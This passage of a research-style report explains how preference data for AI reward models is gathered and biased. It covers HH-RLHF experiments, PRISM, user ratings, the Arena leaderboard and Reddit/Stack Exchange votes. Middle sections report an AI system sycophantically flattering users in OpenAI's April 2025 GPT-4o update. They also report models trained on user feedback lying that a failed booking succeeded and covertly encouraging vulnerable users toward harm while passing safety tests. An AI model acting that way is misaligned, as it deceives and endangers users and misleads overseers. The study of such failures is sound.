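Kobalczyk and van der Schaar liken each comparison to a treatment in a medical trial, and ask when the observed judgments reveal what people would have chosen if they had received other comparisons. One condition is no confounding, which means that the comparisons people receive are unrelated to what they would prefer. The developer can relax this condition by recording what kind of person made each judgment and analyzing each kind separately. But then every kind of person must have some chance of judging every kind of comparison, a condition called overlap.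 No dataset could satisfy this for every possible text, so Kobalczyk and van der Schaar require it only for the features that affect people's preferences, such as topic, tone and correctness.

This adjustment conflicts with privacy. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google disconnect conversations from user accounts before using them for training or sending them to outside reviewers. That makes it harder to know whether a set of similar preferences came from one profession or from the general public.

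### The helpfulness and harmlessness experiment

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar then measured what happens when the people who write different prompts also judge by different standards. They used HH-RLHF, a set of comparisons Anthropic released in 2022. Annotators had judged helpfulness on ordinary requests and harmlessness on prompts meant to provoke harmful answers. A reward model trained on these comparisons therefore gets no judgments of how helpful an answer to a provocative prompt is, or how harmful an answer to an ordinary one is.

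Both omissions matter. Someone locked out of their house may ask how to pick a lock, which sounds like a provocation but deserves a useful answer. Another person may innocently ask how to clean a bathroom and be told to mix two dangerous chemicals.

Testing these cases required judgments that Anthropic's annotators had not made. Siththaranjan and colleagues had produced them synthetically in 2024 by labeling the ordinary requests for harmlessness and the provocative ones for helpfulness. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used these judgments to create six training sets of 30,000 comparisons, each with an equal number of judgments for the two objectives. The sets differed only in $\rho$, the probability that the objective matched the type of prompt. At $\rho = 1$, the objective always matches, as in the original data. At $\rho = 0.5$, the type of prompt does not predict the objective.

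They trained three kinds of reward model on each set. All three used the same numerical representations of prompts and answers, produced by the language model Llama-3-8B, and were given the objective to apply.

The base model is a single network that takes both the text and the objective as input. The multihead model first builds a shared representation from the text alone, then passes it to one of two scoring networks. The adversarial model adds another network that is trained to predict the objective from the shared representation. Training adjusts the representation so that this prediction fails but the model can still predict people's preferences. This is meant to discard clues about the type of prompt and keep the features that make an answer helpful or harmless.

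The table shows how often each model picked the preferred answer in comparisons it had not seen. Guessing would score 50%. "Other type" means the model judged helpfulness on provocative prompts or harmlessness on ordinary ones.

| Share matched in training ($\rho$) | Other type: base | Other type: multihead | Other type: adversarial | Usual type: base | Usual type: multihead | Usual type: adversarial |
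|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 54.9% | 53.8% | 53.5% | 64.1% | 67.9% | 68.4% |
| 0.9 | 55.9% | 56.3% | 58.9% | 64.2% | 67.9% | 68.4% |
| 0.8 | 56.7% | 58.6% | 61.3% | 63.7% | 67.6% | 67.9% |
| 0.7 | 58.4% | 60.6% | 62.3% | 62.5% | 67.2% | 67.6% |
| 0.6 | 59.6% | 62.4% | 63.0% | 61.3% | 67.0% | 67.3% |
| 0.5 | 60.0% | 62.9% | 63.7% | 60.9% | 66.0% | 66.3% |

When the training data included no mixed cases, every model scored below 55% on the other type of prompt. A developer who tested only on the usual type would have missed this and chosen the adversarial model, which scored best on that type but worst on the other. Once the training data included some mixed cases, the adversarial model became the best on both types.

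Full mixing raised the adversarial model's accuracy on the other type from 53.5% to 63.7% and lowered it on the usual type from 68.4% to 66.3%. This loss is unsurprising because the training sets were all the same size, so each mixed comparison replaced one of the usual type. More than half of the gain came from the first 10% of mixed comparisons, which didn't measurably lower accuracy on the usual type.

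The right amount of mixing depends on how the reward model will be used. If one in ten cases is of the other type, the adversarial model would score about 66.9% overall with no mixing, 67.5% with 10% mixing and 66.0% with 50% mixing. These differences are small, but they suggest that a developer can get most of the benefit without giving up realistic prompts.

The exact numbers may be unreliable because the labels for the other type were synthetic and may contain errors that human judgments wouldn't. The researchers also trained only small networks on top of a fixed language model, and a fully trained reward model might generalize better. The experiment was easier than real use in one way, because the researchers gave the models each annotator's objective, whereas ordinary users don't state whether they want accuracy, comfort or a quick answer. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar suggest asking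 people for the reasons behind their choices or inferring their aims from earlier conversations, although the latter again requires personal data.

### What happens when participants choose their topics

PRISM, a dataset that Kirk and colleagues published in 2024, shows that the link between people and prompts also appears in less sharply divided tasks. They recruited 1,500 participants from 75 countries and recorded about 8,000 conversations with 21 language models. They asked each participant for up to six conversations: two on anything they liked, two about values and two about something controversial. Participants wrote their own prompts within these categories and then rated the answers.

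The topics people raised varied with their gender, age and location. Women and non-binary participants were more likely than men to talk about gender and LGBTQ+ identity. People aged 55 and over were more likely than those under 25 to ask about elections or travel. Participants in the United States asked about abortion more often than those in almost every other region.

A reward model trained on these ratings would therefore learn how to discuss abortion disproportionately from Americans, even though the researchers worked hard to recruit people elsewhere. Recruiting diverse participants doesn't ensure that a diverse group judges each topic. If Americans rate answers about abortion higher than other participants do, they may have different preferences, or they may have asked different questions and received different answers.

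PRISM has an advantage over most company data here because Kirk and colleagues linked every rating to a survey of the participant. An analyst can therefore give more weight to groups that rarely raised a topic. But if only three people from a region asked about abortion, weighting makes those three represent the whole region, and if nobody there asked, weighting can't supply the missing ratings.

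Letting participants choose their own topics is still valuable. They know what they wanted to find out, and researchers can also learn how they would use an assistant from the topics they avoid. If Kirk and colleagues had given everyone the same list of questions, they could have compared groups more cleanly but would not have learned what each group wanted to discuss.

### Assigning some prompts at random

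Kobalczyk and van der Schaar describe random assignment across a representative population as the gold standard. In practice, a developer can randomly assign a share of the prompts and leave the rest of the collection as it is. Some people would judge answers to their own questions, and others would judge answers to questions from the shared pool. If annotators work to different objectives, the developer can also apply each objective to some prompts that would normally be judged under the other.

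In the HH-RLHF experiment, getting 10% mixed comparisons would require assigning 20% of prompts at random, because half of the random assignments would match the usual objective by chance. Developers with more than two groups would need to assign a larger share at random to get enough judgments for every combination of group and topic.

The randomly assigned prompts can also show whether relying on users' own prompts is a problem, because the developer can have randomly chosen users judge the same pair of answers that the original user judged. If experts who asked about drug interactions prefer the technical answer 90% of the time and randomly chosen users prefer it 36% of the time, the developer has to decide whom the assistant should suit. The assistant might learn to ask how much the person knows, or to infer it from the conversation. If the two groups agree, the developer can rely on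 users' own prompts with more confidence.

Random prompts don't separate features that always occur together in the answers. In another experiment, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar trained reward models on answers rated for truthfulness and for following instructions. Their preference rule weighted truthfulness at one quarter and following instructions at three quarters. When the two qualities were uncorrelated in the training comparisons, the model was right on 64.5% of test cases where they favored different answers. When the correlation was 0.6, close to the 0.63 in the full dataset, accuracy fell to 59.7%. To separate the two qualities, a developer would need to add answers that are truthful but ignore an instruction, or that follow it but contain a falsehood.

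The main drawback of random assignment is that it is less realistic. A stranger doesn't know what the applicant left out of the cover letter, how often they have rewritten it, or how badly they need the job. A layperson assigned a question about drug interactions may prefer the plain answer because they don't realize it omits a dangerous exception, so their vote reflects a lack of knowledge as much as a preference. The developer can reduce this problem by assigning prompts only to people who could plausibly have asked them, such as patients and doctors for questions about medicines, and by letting annotators say that they can't judge. Both steps make assignment less random, so the developer also needs to record who could have received each prompt and who declined it.

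## Ratings that users volunteer

A developer can also let users decide which answers get judged. Most chatbots have rating buttons under each answer, and most users ignore them. At Meta, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* that users gave a "Love" reaction (a heart emoji) to about 0.1% of the company's chatbot messages.

People click because an answer delighted or annoyed them, so whether a rating exists depends partly on what it would have been. Statisticians call such data "missing not at random", and *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) applies the term to chatbot ratings. If people clicked at random, even a small share of ratings would be a fair sample.

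### What silence does to a rating

Suppose an assistant gives flattering feedback on 10,000 cover letters and corrective feedback on another 10,000. The flattery satisfies 60% of users and the corrections satisfy 70%. Satisfied users click "up" 4% of the time after flattery but only 1% of the time after a correction, perhaps because they have left to fix the letter. Dissatisfied users click "down" 1% of the time in both cases.

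| | Flattering answers | Corrective answers |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied users | 6,000 | 7,000 |
| "Up" clicks | 240 | 70 |
| Dissatisfied users | 4,000 | 3,000 |
| "Down" clicks | 40 | 30 |
| Users who click nothing | 9,720 | 9,900 |
| Approval among those who click | 86% | 70% |

Corrections satisfy more people, but flattery is rated higher and receives 280 of the 380 ratings. Collecting ten times as many ratings would give the same percentages and make the developer more confident in the wrong conclusion.

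In general, if a share $q$ of users is satisfied, satisfied users click "up" at rate $a$ and dissatisfied users click "down" at rate $b$, then

$$\frac{\text{up clicks}}{\text{down clicks}} = \frac{q}{1-q} \times \frac{a}{b}$$

For flattery this is 1.5 × 4 = 6, and for corrections it is 2.33 × 1 = 2.33. If $a/b$ were 4 for every kind of answer, all approval figures would be too high, but corrections would still rank first. Flattery ranks first instead because users' willingness to click varies with the kind of answer.

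The developer can't detect this from the clicks. For each kind of answer they know two numbers, the share of "up" clicks and the share of "down" clicks, but there are three unknowns. The clicks on flattery would look the same if 90% of users were satisfied, with 2.7% of them clicking "up" and 4% of the others clicking "down".

Suppose a reward model scores each kind of answer by the logarithm of its up-to-down ratio. Flattery then scores 0.94 points higher than corrections, although corrections should score 0.44 points higher based on true satisfaction. If the assistant starts by giving each kind half the time, ideal optimization with a $\beta$ of 0.5 raises flattery to 87% of answers. The share of satisfied users falls from 65% to 61%, while approval among those who click rises from 82% to 85%. Companies usually check an update with an A/B test, which shows the new version to some randomly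 chosen users and the old version to others. If the test relies on the same buttons, this update will look like an improvement.

Volunteered ratings can also make a system look worse than it is. Morandi and Viswanathan assume that unhappy users are more likely to leave a rating. In their simulations, the average rating was 25 to 43 percentage points away from the true quality. Developers therefore can't assume that ratings are too positive and subtract a standard correction.

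### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the more detailed of its two postmortems, the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including better use of memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes the user ratings probably made the problem worse, because they can favor agreeable answers.

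Before release, the model did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the users who tried it in A/B tests seemed to like it. OpenAI's measures in such tests include thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. Some expert testers thought the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems, but its launch checks didn't include a test for sycophancy. It released the model despite the testers' unease because the test results were good.

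By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began returning users to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In its earlier postmortem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and said it planned to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

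OpenAI then added sycophancy tests to its launch process. It also committed to blocking a launch over behavior problems even when A/B tests look good, and to giving hands-on testing more weight. For some updates, it planned an early trial with volunteer users, although they too are self-selected.

The episode resembles the cover letter example, but it doesn't confirm that silence was the cause. Neither postmortem gives click rates for different kinds of answers or reports an experiment that isolates the new signal's effect. Many users may have liked the flattery when they read it. A reward model can also learn sycophancy from paid comparisons if annotators prefer the flattering answer.

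### Training on simulated and real users

Researchers had warned about user ratings before the GPT-4o update. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained small models, mainly Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. In one setting, the assistant tried to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed with an error the user did not see. The assistant learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, because users tended to rate honest error reports badly.

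In another setting, users talked about temptations such as drug use. The researchers made 2% of them gullible or overdependent on the assistant, and had these users reward it for encouraging them to give in. The model learned to encourage these users while giving the other 98% appropriate advice. It scored no differently from the original model on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, probably because the tests contained few of the cues that triggered this encouragement.

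The remedies were unreliable. Adding safety examples improved the test scores but did little to reduce the harmful behavior, even when those examples made up 75% of the training data. When another model filtered out harmful conversations, the booking assistant stopped lying about its success but learned to talk users out of booking.

Williams and colleagues designed the simulated users to reward bad answers, so the experiments show what training on such ratings can do, but not how common the ratings are. No later study appears to have repeated the 2% experiment with real users, which would be hard to do ethically. If the result holds for real users, adjusting for those who don't leave ratings won't fix the problem, because the vulnerable users really do approve of the harmful answers.

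Han and colleagues at Meta ran the closest test with real users. They trained a reward model on a million messages to predict whether a message would get a Love reaction, counting every message without one as a negative example. In the cover letter example, that would mean comparing 2.4% for flattery with 0.7% for corrections. They then trained three versions of the chatbot, varying the weight on this reward while keeping the weights for helpfulness and safety fixed, and randomly assigned users to them.

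| Weight on Love reward | Change in Love reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Messages containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The rise in "bye" shows how the timing of people's clicks can affect what a model learns. Users often left a heart as they ended a conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. Both versions trained on the Love reward asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. The version that gave this reward more weight sometimes said goodbye turn after turn, especially when the user's message was unclear.

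The reward model also penalized some appropriate refusals, since people rarely like being refused, and filtering the training data barely reduced this. It was poor at distinguishing factual answers from false ones, but good at predicting clicks. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its average score had a correlation of 0.95 with changes in the Love reaction rate.

### How a comparison site picks the contestants

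On public comparison sites, a visitor types any prompt, reads replies from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. Visitors choose the prompts and whether to vote, but the site chooses which models reply.

The best known of these sites, Arena, opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena. It turns votes into a ranking with the Bradley–Terry model. Under Arena's policy, updated in April 2026, every contest includes at least one publicly available model, and at least 20% of contests are between two such models. Public models usually have an equal chance of appearing, but Arena shows new and leading ones more often, partly to improve visitors' experience.

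Arena reweights votes to keep the uneven pairing of models from biasing the ranking. If one pair appears ten times as often as another, each vote on it can count a tenth as much. Reweighting can correct for uneven pairing if every relevant pair has some chance of being compared. It doesn't correct for who visits, what they ask, or which visitors leave without voting.

Companies can also enter unreleased models under anonymous labels. Arena collects at least 1,000 votes on each, tells the company the result privately and shares conversation data to help it improve the model. A company may test several variants and withdraw any of them.

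### The Leaderboard Illusion

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that these arrangements favored a few large companies. They analyzed 2 million contests involving 243 models from 42 providers. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the site, and they began the study after noticing that one of Cohere's models seemed to appear less often than its rivals.

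Singh and colleagues found that Meta had tested 27 private variants ahead of its Llama 4 release in 2025. On their busiest days, individual models from Google and OpenAI took part in up to 34% of contests, while the highest figure for the startup Reka was 3.3%. The researchers estimated that Google received 19.2% of all Arena's data and OpenAI 20.4%, compared with 29.7% for 83 open-weight models combined. They also counted 205 models that Arena had retired without notice, in most cases by almost never showing them, while its official list of retired models had 47.

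Testing many variants can raise a score by luck. Singh and colleagues submitted the same model twice and got scores of 1052 and 1069, each with a margin of error of about 20 points. Four other models ranked between the two copies. A margin of 20 implies a standard error of about 10, so the best of 27 identical copies would score about 20 points too high on average.

Arena replied that the two scores were within each other's margin of error, so they didn't show a real difference. It rejected the study's simulation, in which private testing added as much as 100 points, because the result depended on an arbitrary assumption about how much variants differ. By Arena's analysis, 50 tests with 3,000 votes add about 11 points, and the advantage disappears as new votes come in. Arena also said that it deliberately showed the best models more often, whoever made them, and that its policy, published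 in March 2024, let any company test privately.

New votes remove the part of the advantage that comes from luck, as Arena says, but not the part that comes from choosing the variant its visitors like best. Arena considers this selection a benefit because it helps companies find their best models, but that depends on whether its visitors want what other users want. On his blog, the programmer Willison (2025) quoted Arena's statement that Meta should have made clearer that its Llama 4 entry was a version customized for human preference. He also criticized Arena's first response to the study for ignoring the main problem, that companies could test dozens of models and publish only the best score.

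Arena agreed to some changes. It now keeps a public list of retired models. If a company tested a model privately before release, Arena marks the model's score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. Companies can still test many variants and keep the unsuccessful ones private, although Singh and colleagues had called for Arena to limit the number of variants and publish every score.

The unequal shares of data matter because companies can train on what they receive. Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a 7-billion-parameter model, with 0%, 30% and 70% of the training examples from Arena. On a set of 500 difficult Arena prompts, the three versions beat a reference model 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9% of the time, respectively. On MMLU, a general knowledge test, the version with 70% Arena data scored 65.9% and the version with none scored 66.5%. Arena objected that a language model,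 not its visitors, had judged the answers to the 500 prompts, so the experiment doesn't show how much training on Arena data would raise a company's Arena score. It does suggest that Arena data mainly teaches a model to handle the kind of prompts people send to Arena.

### compar:IA, a public site in France

The French government runs its own site for comparing AI models, partly because companies keep most preference data private and most public data is in English. Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues (2026) report in *compar:IA* that the site collected more than 600,000 prompts and 250,000 votes between October 2024 and February 2026, with about 89% of the data in French. Visitors can continue the conversation, react to individual messages and vote on the whole exchange. The site then reveals which of its 104 models replied and estimates how much energy they used.

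Natural science and technology made up 18% of topics and education 14%, while health and law each made up about 3%. Use in schools probably explains part of this. Workshops and courses use the site, and a national digital skills program expects to bring more than 1.5 million students to it in 2026.

Visitors don't need an account, and the site collects no information about age, occupation or education. This makes it easier to take part and protects privacy, but analysts can't reweight the votes to match the population, as they can with the PRISM dataset. Termignon and colleagues believe that visitors are unusually interested in AI and digital tools. Because the site may publish any prompt, people avoid submitting confidential work. Some visitors write short prompts to test the models instead of asking for help they need, and the site's publicity may encourage questions about French culture.

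The votes have their own biases. Visitors may favor long, confident or emoji-filled answers, or models that reply faster, and some vote without reading both answers carefully. Termignon and colleagues describe their ranking as indicative only. Unlike most companies, they release the data for others to check, after removing the roughly 5% of conversations in which a filter detects personal information. The license prohibits developers from training on answers from proprietary models and some open-weight ones, so part of the data is useful only for research and evaluation.

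### Using volunteered ratings well

Despite these problems, volunteered ratings come from people who know what they meant by a prompt, while contractors have to guess. Users can also find out whether the code ran or the advice worked. OpenAI still considers a thumbs-down useful because it usually means something went wrong.

Volunteered ratings are also cheap and plentiful. If users rated only 0.1% of the 100 million answers an assistant gave each day, it would collect 100,000 ratings. Buying that many human judgments would cost $100,000 a day at $1 each, the low end of Lambert's estimate.

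The most direct correction is to ask a random sample of users whether they were satisfied. If 60% of those who received flattery say yes, and 2.4% of all flattered users clicked "up", the developer can infer that 4% of the satisfied flattered users clicked. Each "up" after flattery then represents 25 satisfied users, and every other click in the example represents 100. The 240 "up" clicks represent 6,000 people and the 40 "down" clicks represent 4,000, which recovers the true figure of 60%. Some people will ignore the survey too, so this reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it.

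Morandi and Viswanathan propose a method for when no survey is available. They group conversations by topic, estimate quality within each group and weight the groups by their share of all conversations. In simulations based on a public dataset, the method came within 4 to 13 points of the true quality, but only when they gave it rough information about how often satisfied and dissatisfied users click. Without that information, similar methods missed by 22 to 33 points. They suggest estimating these click rates from the ratings, but raw counts mix satisfaction with willingness to click, so a survey would be a safer source. Grouping by topic would also not fix the cover letter example, because both kinds of answer are about the same topic.

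Developers can also limit how they use the ratings. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta trained character chatbots for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta found signals from users noisy even after extensive filtering, so it used trained annotators' judgments as the main reward. It used predictions of whether a user would click "thumbs up" or continue the conversation only to help select example answers for training. The annotators judged some real conversations, which Meta sampled so that no character supplied more than 3% of them. Seven of the eight versions Meta tested after launch increased engagement, which was its goal, though people can spend more time with a chatbot without being better off.

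Measuring satisfaction later has a similar limitation. Han and colleagues found that when the share of a new user's messages with a Love reaction was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8% higher. This is some evidence that the reactions reflect more than a passing mood, but people may also return to an assistant that flatters them. To find out whether the answers are good, a developer needs qualified people to check a random sample, including answers that nobody rated.

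## Votes and rankings found on the internet

Users of Reddit, a collection of discussion forums, and Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, vote replies up or down, and the sites publish the scores. A developer can turn these votes into comparisons without hiring annotators. The developer uses a post as the prompt, two replies to it as the answers, and the reply with the higher score as the preferred answer.

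Votes and rankings found on the internet provide millions of comparisons at almost no cost. But people vote for a forum reply because it helped them, made them laugh or took their side, and the score doesn't show which.

### The Stanford Human Preferences dataset

A widely used example is the Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP), by Ethayarajh, Zhang and colleagues at Stanford (2023). It contains 385,563 comparisons from 18 subreddits (Reddit forums), each with at least 100,000 subscribers. People mostly used these subreddits to ask questions with at least partly objective answers, so AskScience was included but AskAmericans wasn't.

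Reddit makes it hard to retrieve more than the 1,000 top-scoring posts in a subreddit, so the researchers started with those and searched for 25 posts similar to each, which gave them up to 7,500 posts per subreddit. They kept unedited text posts with a score of at least 10 and replies with a score of at least 2. (A score is one plus the upvotes minus the downvotes.) They left out replies by moderators, deleted accounts and the person who asked the question. They collected at most 50 replies per post so that a few popular posts wouldn't dominate.

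The mix of topics in SHP still depends on what Reddit users like to discuss. Two subreddits about cooking and baking supply 25% of the comparisons, while the one for medical questions supplies 2%. A reward model trained on the whole dataset therefore learns from far more comparisons about cooking than about medicine.

### Why the preferred reply must come later

Early replies have more time to collect readers and votes. Ethayarajh and colleagues therefore included a pair of replies only if the higher-scoring one was posted later.

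Suppose the job applicant posts the cover letter on a careers forum. One person replies at 9:00 and another at 13:00. One reply praises the letter and the other points out the misspelled company name. The early reply gets 1,000 readers and the late one gets 400.

| Early reply (9:00) | Late reply (13:00) | Preferred by score alone | With the time rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Praise: 5% upvote it, 50 votes | Correction: 10% upvote it, 40 votes | Praise | Discarded |
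| Praise: 5% upvote it, 50 votes | Correction: 15% upvote it, 60 votes | Correction | Kept |
| Correction: 10% upvote it, 100 votes | Praise: 5% upvote it, 20 votes | Correction | Discarded |

In the first row, the praise has more votes only because more people saw it, and the rule removes the pair. In the third row, the scores rank the replies correctly, but the rule removes that pair too. With these numbers of readers, a late reply outscores an earlier one only if the share of its readers who like it is more than 2.5 times as large.

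The rule also means that the first reply to a post can appear in SHP only as the less preferred one, even if it is correct. Later replies may differ in other ways, perhaps because their writers had read the earlier ones or spent more time writing, and a reward model could learn to favor those differences. One item in SHP's published list of filters gives the time order backwards, which could mislead anyone rebuilding the dataset. The introduction and the recorded time gaps both follow the rule described here.

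In *LitBench*, Fein, Russo and colleagues (2025) tested such filters on short stories from the subreddit WritingPrompts. They trained 1-billion-parameter reward models on different selections of pairs. Accuracy leveled off at 65% with 395,000 pairs chosen without regard to time and at 70% with 1.03 million pairs that followed the time rule, but the second model strongly favored longer stories. They then removed pairs until longer and shorter stories won equally often. Training on the remaining 43,827 pairs gave higher accuracy than either larger set.

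The test pairs had passed the same filters, so part of this gain probably comes from training on the same kind of pair. Accuracy at predicting votes can also mislead if a language model recognizes a popular text from pretraining instead of judging it. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) warns that this may happen because popular texts are copied more often across the web. Fein and colleagues reduced this risk by testing only on stories posted after January 2, 2023.

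### Who decides which replies compete

Several groups select content before a developer downloads it, starting with the people who post. *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments* (Glenski and Weninger, 2016) cites a rule of thumb that about 1% of a site's users contribute new content, 9% edit or vote, and 90% only read. Reddit's users are also disproportionately male and from developed, Western, English-speaking countries.

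Moderators remove some replies. On AskHistorians, for instance, they expect answers to cite sources. Removing baseless answers makes the forum more reliable, but a reward model trained on it may get few examples of a baseless answer losing to a careful one.

Ranking algorithms determine which of the remaining replies people see. When Glenski and Weninger studied Reddit, it showed only the top 200 comments on a post by default, although popular posts often drew thousands. Most comments never received a vote.

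Finally, a comparison needs at least two replies with different scores. *WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a study by Alibaba's Qwen team and Fudan University, found that most Stack Exchange posts have only one reply, which keeps them out of the data. Some of these questions were probably obscure, but others may have received a first answer so good that nobody had anything to add.

### How one early vote changes the final score

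Voters can usually see the current score, which may influence them. Ordinary voting records can't show how much, because a good comment would attract upvotes anyway. Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013), in *Social Influence Bias*, measured the effect with a five-month experiment on a news site similar to Reddit. They randomly gave some of 101,281 comments an extra upvote or downvote and left others unchanged.

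An extra upvote made the next viewer 32% more likely to upvote the comment and raised its final score by 25% on average. An extra downvote attracted both more downvotes and corrective upvotes, which canceled each other out. *Science paper on Social Influence Bias* (Taylor, 2013) reports little evidence that the upvote simply drew in more positive people. At least part of the effect came from people changing their opinion. MIT News reported that this herding occurred for stories about politics, business, and culture and society, but not for economics, IT or general news.

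Glenski and Weninger found a different pattern on Reddit, where they cast random votes on about 62,000 posts and 68,000 comments and left others unchanged. An upvote raised the final scores of posts by 11% on average but did not significantly change the average final score of comments. A downvote lowered the scores of comments by 37%. The results may differ from those of the 2013 experiment because that site listed comments by time, while Reddit ranks them by votes, so a single downvote may be enough to push a comment out of the 200 that are visible.

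The time rule in SHP doesn't prevent herding. Suppose two equally good replies would each have ended with 40 votes, but the later one gets a stray upvote at the start and ends with 50. The dataset then records that people preferred the later reply. If the early upvotes are random, they only add noise, which matters less as the dataset grows. Herding is more harmful if the first voters favor funny or quick-to-read replies and later voters follow them.

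Requiring a larger gap between the scores should remove many of these accidents. Fein and colleagues dropped pairs that differed by less than 25%, and Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest training on pairs in which one reply has at least twice the other's score. However, Wang and colleagues trained separate models on Stack Exchange pairs with small and large gaps and found that neither was consistently better.

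### Anthropic's use of web votes in 2021

Anthropic tried web votes as a preliminary stage of training, before it had collected much human feedback of its own. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) calls this preference model pretraining. The researchers trained a language model on text in the usual way, then trained it to predict millions of judgments from the web, and then fine-tuned it on a small set of relevant comparisons.

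They used three sources:

- Stack Exchange supplied 5.8 million pairs. An answer's score was $\log_2(1 + \text{upvotes})$, rounded to the nearest whole number, plus one if the person asking had accepted it. An accepted answer with 3 upvotes therefore tied with an unaccepted one with 10, and the researchers used only pairs with different scores.
- Reddit supplied 1.1 million pairs from a hand-picked list of subreddits. The comment with more upvotes won, whenever it appeared.
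- Wikipedia supplied 1.4 million pairs from edits that undid suspected vandalism. The restored text counted as better than the vandalized text.

The extra stage helped most when there were few final comparisons. With 500, it substantially improved the accuracy of models with more than about 1 billion parameters, on tasks as different as ranking summaries and judging ethical questions. The gain was smaller with 5,000 comparisons.

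The researchers also got better results when they taught the model two simpler lessons from each pair, that the winner is good and that the loser is bad, instead of the exact ranking. This raised accuracy after fine-tuning by another 5 points with 500 comparisons and 2 points with 5,000. They suggest that a detailed ranking learned from forum users may conflict with the final task, and the model then has to unlearn it.

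### Replies from people to people

A good forum reply can be false when an assistant gives it. "I'm a pastry chef and this always works for me" may deserve its votes on a baking forum, but an assistant isn't a pastry chef. OpenAI's reviewers on Project Lily check for claims like this.

Forums also contain few examples of some things an assistant has to do. People who can't or won't answer a question usually don't post, so there are few refusals to compare. Posters also rarely call a software tool and honestly report that it failed, or explain what a language model can and can't do. SHP contains single replies to single questions, so it has no examples of how to handle a user who argues back. Its creators warn that it isn't intended for reducing harm, because it lacks the necessary toxic content, and that the preferred reply isn't always the more factual one.

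Askell and colleagues found early evidence that the source of the text affects how well pretraining transfers. They replaced the losing comment in each Reddit pair with one written by a language model. Pretraining on the altered pairs transferred better to two tasks that included model-written text, but it had no consistent advantage on ethics tests written entirely by people.

### Current use and tests on AI answers

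Web votes are still used in 2026, although many reward models rely on other data. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), for example, introduces comparisons labeled by human annotators and measures them against three other preference datasets, none of which is SHP. Stanford NLP's *SHP-2* extends SHP to Stack Exchange and has 4.8 million comparisons. *EnGRICH* (2026) trains a reward model on a mixture that includes LitBench's story pairs.

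SHP mostly appears in research on training methods. *Pref-CTRL* (2026) and *Distributed Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) both use it but describe its labels by score alone, without mentioning that the earlier reply in each pair always loses. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) explains the time rule. But it grades models trained on SHP with a reward model trained partly on SHP, so a good grade may show little more than agreement with the same voters.

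Wang and colleagues tested most directly whether a model can learn to judge AI answers from web votes. They trained a separate copy of the same 7-billion-parameter model on data from each of several sites, using 800,000 pairs of replies per site, paired by net votes. The table shows how often each copy chose the better AI answer; guessing would score 50%. It also includes ArmoRM, an existing open reward model, for comparison.

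| Training data | Votes on Arena | Questions with checkable answers | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quora | 60.2% | 57.7% | 69.0% | 60.9% |
| Reddit | 55.1% | 59.4% | 77.0% | 60.7% |
| Stack Exchange | 62.8% | 62.1% | 84.4% | 72.5% |
| Stack Exchange, math only | 62.9% | 62.0% | 83.3% | 75.0% |
| ArmoRM | 60.2% | 64.3% | 89.8% | 75.4% |

The choice of site mattered much more than the topic. Reddit votes predicted the preferences of Arena's visitors barely better than guessing, while Stack Exchange votes predicted them better than ArmoRM did. Votes on math answers alone worked about as well as votes from all of Stack Exchange. This seems to conflict with SHP, where a model trained on cooking votes predicted votes about cars poorly. Both results could hold if each forum has its own customs, which affect its votes but have little to do with the quality of AI answers.

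Wang and colleagues then trained models of three sizes on 15 million Stack Exchange pairs. More data made all of them better at spotting answers with planted errors or irrelevant content. On questions with correct answers, the largest model (72 billion parameters) improved steadily, while the smallest didn't improve. On subjective preferences, more data didn't help at any size. The researchers suspect this is partly because their models learned to rely less on length and formatting, which many human and AI judges still reward.

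Despite the shortage of refusals, the two larger models scored above 90% on RewardBench's safety questions. But with more training, the models became too cautious about harmless questions that sound dangerous, like the one about picking a lock. The tests mostly covered chat, code, math and safety, so they provide little evidence about tool use or how a model describes itself.

Like Anthropic, Wang and colleagues found web votes most useful as a first stage of training. When they then fine-tuned the 72-billion-parameter model on about 7,000 human comparisons, this first stage raised its accuracy on one coding test from 70.5% to 78.8%. When they fine-tuned on 800,000 comparisons, the first stage made almost no difference, with accuracy at 82.3% without it and 82.4% with it. They also used it in Qwen's internal training, where the resulting assistant's score rose from 56.6 to 64.5 on an in-house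 coding benchmark and from 73.5 to 78.1 on creative writing.

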